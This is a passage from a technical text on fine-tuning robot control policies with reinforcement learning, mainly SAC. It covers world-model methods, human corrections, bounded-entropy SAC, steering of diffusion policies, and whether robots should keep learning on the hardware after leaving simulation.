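Most fine-tuning tests used a second simulator, Brax, in place of the real machine. A simulated Booster T1 humanoid learned to walk at up to 1.5 m/s after pre-training that covered only speeds up to 1 m/s. Fine-tuning took 40,000 steps, equivalent to 800 s on a robot. When SAC, PPO and FastTD3 learned directly from mean actions in Brax, without a world model, their performance collapsed. Mean actions alone provide too little variety, and LIFT makes up for this with imagined exploration in its world model.

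The world model needed the physics equations. A model made only of neural networks gave impossible predictions, such as wrong body heights, when the policy tried unfamiliar commands, and the robot did not learn. A high temperature also destabilised learning because it drove exploration into states where the model was uncertain.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned a policy on a real T1. They deliberately started with a weak policy, trained without most of the usual penalties on energy use. It walked in both simulators but failed on the robot, so agreement between two simulators is weak evidence that a policy will work on hardware. After 80 to 590 s of real data, the robot stood more upright and walked more smoothly and steadily. Its return improved in all three training runs.

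This shows that LIFT can work on hardware, but the team did not test a competing method on the robot. The experiment also needed a motion-capture system to measure body height. Each round collected at most 8 s of data and then paused for training, so a few minutes of walking took several hours and many battery changes.

The mean action can still be unsafe without exploration noise. If a learned model overestimates the example joint's braking by 10 per cent, a policy that brakes from 4 rad/s as late as the model allows will hit the real stop at about 1.2 rad/s. To reduce this risk, Huang and colleagues ended an episode whenever the T1 crossed a preset limit, and an operator could also stop the robot remotely. Its joints then switched to a damping mode that resisted movement.

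### Demonstrations and live corrections

People can also steer exploration on the machine itself. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced HIL-SERL, an extension of SERL. According to *Physical AI*, training starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and a person takes over when the robot needs correcting. The corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the replay buffer, and each training batch draws equally from the two, as in RLPD.

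SAC therefore learns from each corrected transition far more often than from each one it generated itself. With 2,000 transitions in the demonstration buffer and 20,000 in the ordinary one, a corrected transition enters a batch about 11 times as often.

Newer methods, such as *ReF-HIL* (2026), keep this pattern. *ReF-HIL* starts with 20 demonstrations per task, and an operator corrects a UR5e robot arm with a hand controller. The method shapes the critic around the commands that people choose. Its five tasks include precision assembly and handling deformable objects.

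The main remaining risk is that the operator looks away or reacts too late. Live correction suits a slow arm much better than the example joint at 4 rad/s, which can reach its stop before a person responds. Even when the correction is timely, the critic gets no data on the failure, so it can keep overestimating the value of the command that would have caused it. A safety filter that stores only executed commands has the same drawback.

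### Bounded entropy and a single demonstration

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning*, reduce the human contribution to one successful demonstration. Their method, SigEnt-SAC, changes the entropy term in the critic's target. Ordinary SAC adds −α log π(a′|s′), which is negative when the policy is narrow. SigEnt-SAC first converts this quantity, separately for each command, into a positive score with an upper limit:

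xᵢ = −log πᵢ(a′ᵢ|s′)

h(xᵢ) = h_max / (1 + exp(−(xᵢ − m)/t))

y = r + γ( min Q̄(s′, a′) + α Σ h(xᵢ) )

Here h_max is the highest score a command can receive, m sets the midpoint, and t sets how gradually the score rises.

Suppose each command has a standard deviation of 0.1 on the scale from −1 to +1. At the centre of the distribution, x is −1.38. With α = 0.2, ordinary SAC adds −0.28 per command inside the bracket, or −1.9 for a robot with seven commands. With h_max = 1, m = 0 and t = 1, SigEnt-SAC adds 0.04 per command, or 0.28 for all seven.

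Wu and colleagues argue that the negative term lowers the critic's estimates around the policy's usual commands, so untried commands look better by comparison and the actor moves towards them. In their simulations, a lower target entropy led to more commands far from the demonstration, which supports the argument.

The new score is not entropy, so the result that the ideal policy is proportional to exp(Q/α) does not apply. The score is always positive, which removes the incentive to fail early that negative entropy can create, but can also reward a policy for taking longer than necessary.

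To restrain the policy further, the method lowers the critic's estimates for commands poorly represented in the data, and it pulls the policy's mean action back towards the demonstration when the two differ by more than a set amount. Within that distance, the policy can improve on what the person did.

Wu and colleagues tested SigEnt-SAC on four real robots, each with one greyscale camera. An arm pushed a cube, a wheeled robot pushed a ball into a goal, and a four-legged robot and a humanoid wove around boxes. Every robot succeeded in all ten test attempts and needed, on average, 41 per cent fewer steps than the demonstration. A policy that only imitated people succeeded in at most 20 per cent of attempts, even with 30 demonstrations.

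Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The hardware tests also did not compare SigEnt-SAC with another reinforcement learning method, so they do not show how much the bounded entropy contributed.

SAC also had limited control over these machines. It chose velocities, such as how fast to walk or turn, and a separate controller moved the joints. This kept SAC's noise away from individual motors. It did not prevent collisions, but the obstacles were light enough for the robots to push aside. The remaining danger is in situations that the demonstration did not cover.

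### Steering a policy that already works

A large robot policy trained on many demonstrations can keep SAC's commands closer to known behaviour. Many such policies are *diffusion* or *flow-matching* models, which convert random numbers into a short sequence of commands. With suitable sampling, the same numbers in the same situation always produce the same commands. A method called DSRL uses reinforcement learning to choose these numbers and leaves the large policy unchanged.

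If the large policy is written f, an ordinary run draws w from a standard Gaussian and executes f(s, w). The steering version trains a small network to choose w:

w ~ N(μ(s), σ(s)²), executed commands = f(s, w)

Setting μ to 0 and σ to 1 restores the original behaviour. SAC treats w as its action, and f becomes part of the machine it controls.

Suppose the example joint is at 0.55 rad and 4 rad/s, and the demonstrators always braked there with 5 to 9 N m. If f has learned this well, ordinary values of w all produce torques in that range. SAC can then explore freely without leaving the viable states, which it could not do by choosing torques directly.

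This protection depends on the demonstrations. If a heavier load requires 9.5 N m of braking, every ordinary w may produce too little, leaving SAC no safe option to learn. Extreme values of w may produce other torques, but the large policy was rarely trained on them. SAC's entropy measures the spread of w rather than of the torques, so it does not show how much the machine's motion varies.

The small network can also forget earlier tasks when it learns a new one. To reduce this forgetting, Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Dream to Remember*, use a world model to generate imagined experience of the earlier tasks and penalise the network for changing its behaviour on them. In simulation, they used SAC to learn new tasks with $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy. Success on earlier tasks rose by 1.6 percentage points with this rehearsal and fell by 30.8 points without it.

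They also improved performance on three tasks with a real Franka arm, but trained entirely inside the world model. They used PPO for imagined data and SAC only for learning through direct interaction. The arm results therefore support the idea of steering a fixed policy but do not test SAC's exploration on hardware.

### Simulation or continued learning on the machine

Vedder argues in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* that reinforcement learning for robots should take place in conventional simulators. The essay compares robots with language models, which first learned by imitation and then became more reliable through reinforcement learning in artificial environments. Vedder expects robots to follow the same path. Engineers would reproduce real situations in simulation, train the policy there and return it to the machine, whereas human correction would have to start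 again with every new task.

Training in simulation keeps falls harmless and lets engineers repeat the whole training run after changing the program. The comparison with language models is weaker for physical contact. A program that checks a mathematical answer returns the same result during training and in use, but a simulated grip or footstep only approximates a real one.

As and colleagues argue for continued learning on the machine because simulators often represent contact and camera images poorly, which limits what a policy can learn in simulation. However, they do not recommend starting on hardware, since learning from scratch is likely to be unsafe and slow. Both sides therefore begin in simulation but disagree about whether learning should stop when the robot starts work.

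In more than 100 training runs on a Franka arm, a Unitree Go1 and a remote-controlled race car, researchers found that simply continuing SAC on the real machine can destroy a good policy. The critic's estimates of each command's value come from the simulator, and some are too high for the real machine. The actor shifts towards those overrated commands, which lead to less familiar states where the critic is even less accurate.

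As and colleagues interrupt this spiral by keeping simulated data in the replay buffer, or by filling it with other data before learning starts. They also restore the full training state from the simulator, lower the actor's learning rate and update the actor only once every M critic updates. In a simplified analysis, the critic's remaining error shrinks by a factor q with each update, so its effect on the actor is at most proportional to

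(actor learning rate) × qᴹ × (initial critic error)

If q is 0.99, the actor learns from a critic that still has 99 per cent of its initial error when M is 1, but only 37 per cent when M is 100. With the complete recipe, SAC improved steadily on all three machines.

Slower actor updates protect a policy that already works, but they also take longer to correct dangerous behavior. If a simulator error causes the example joint to brake too late, the joint may hit its stop several times before the actor changes enough to brake earlier. A safety filter would have to prevent those collisions in the meantime.
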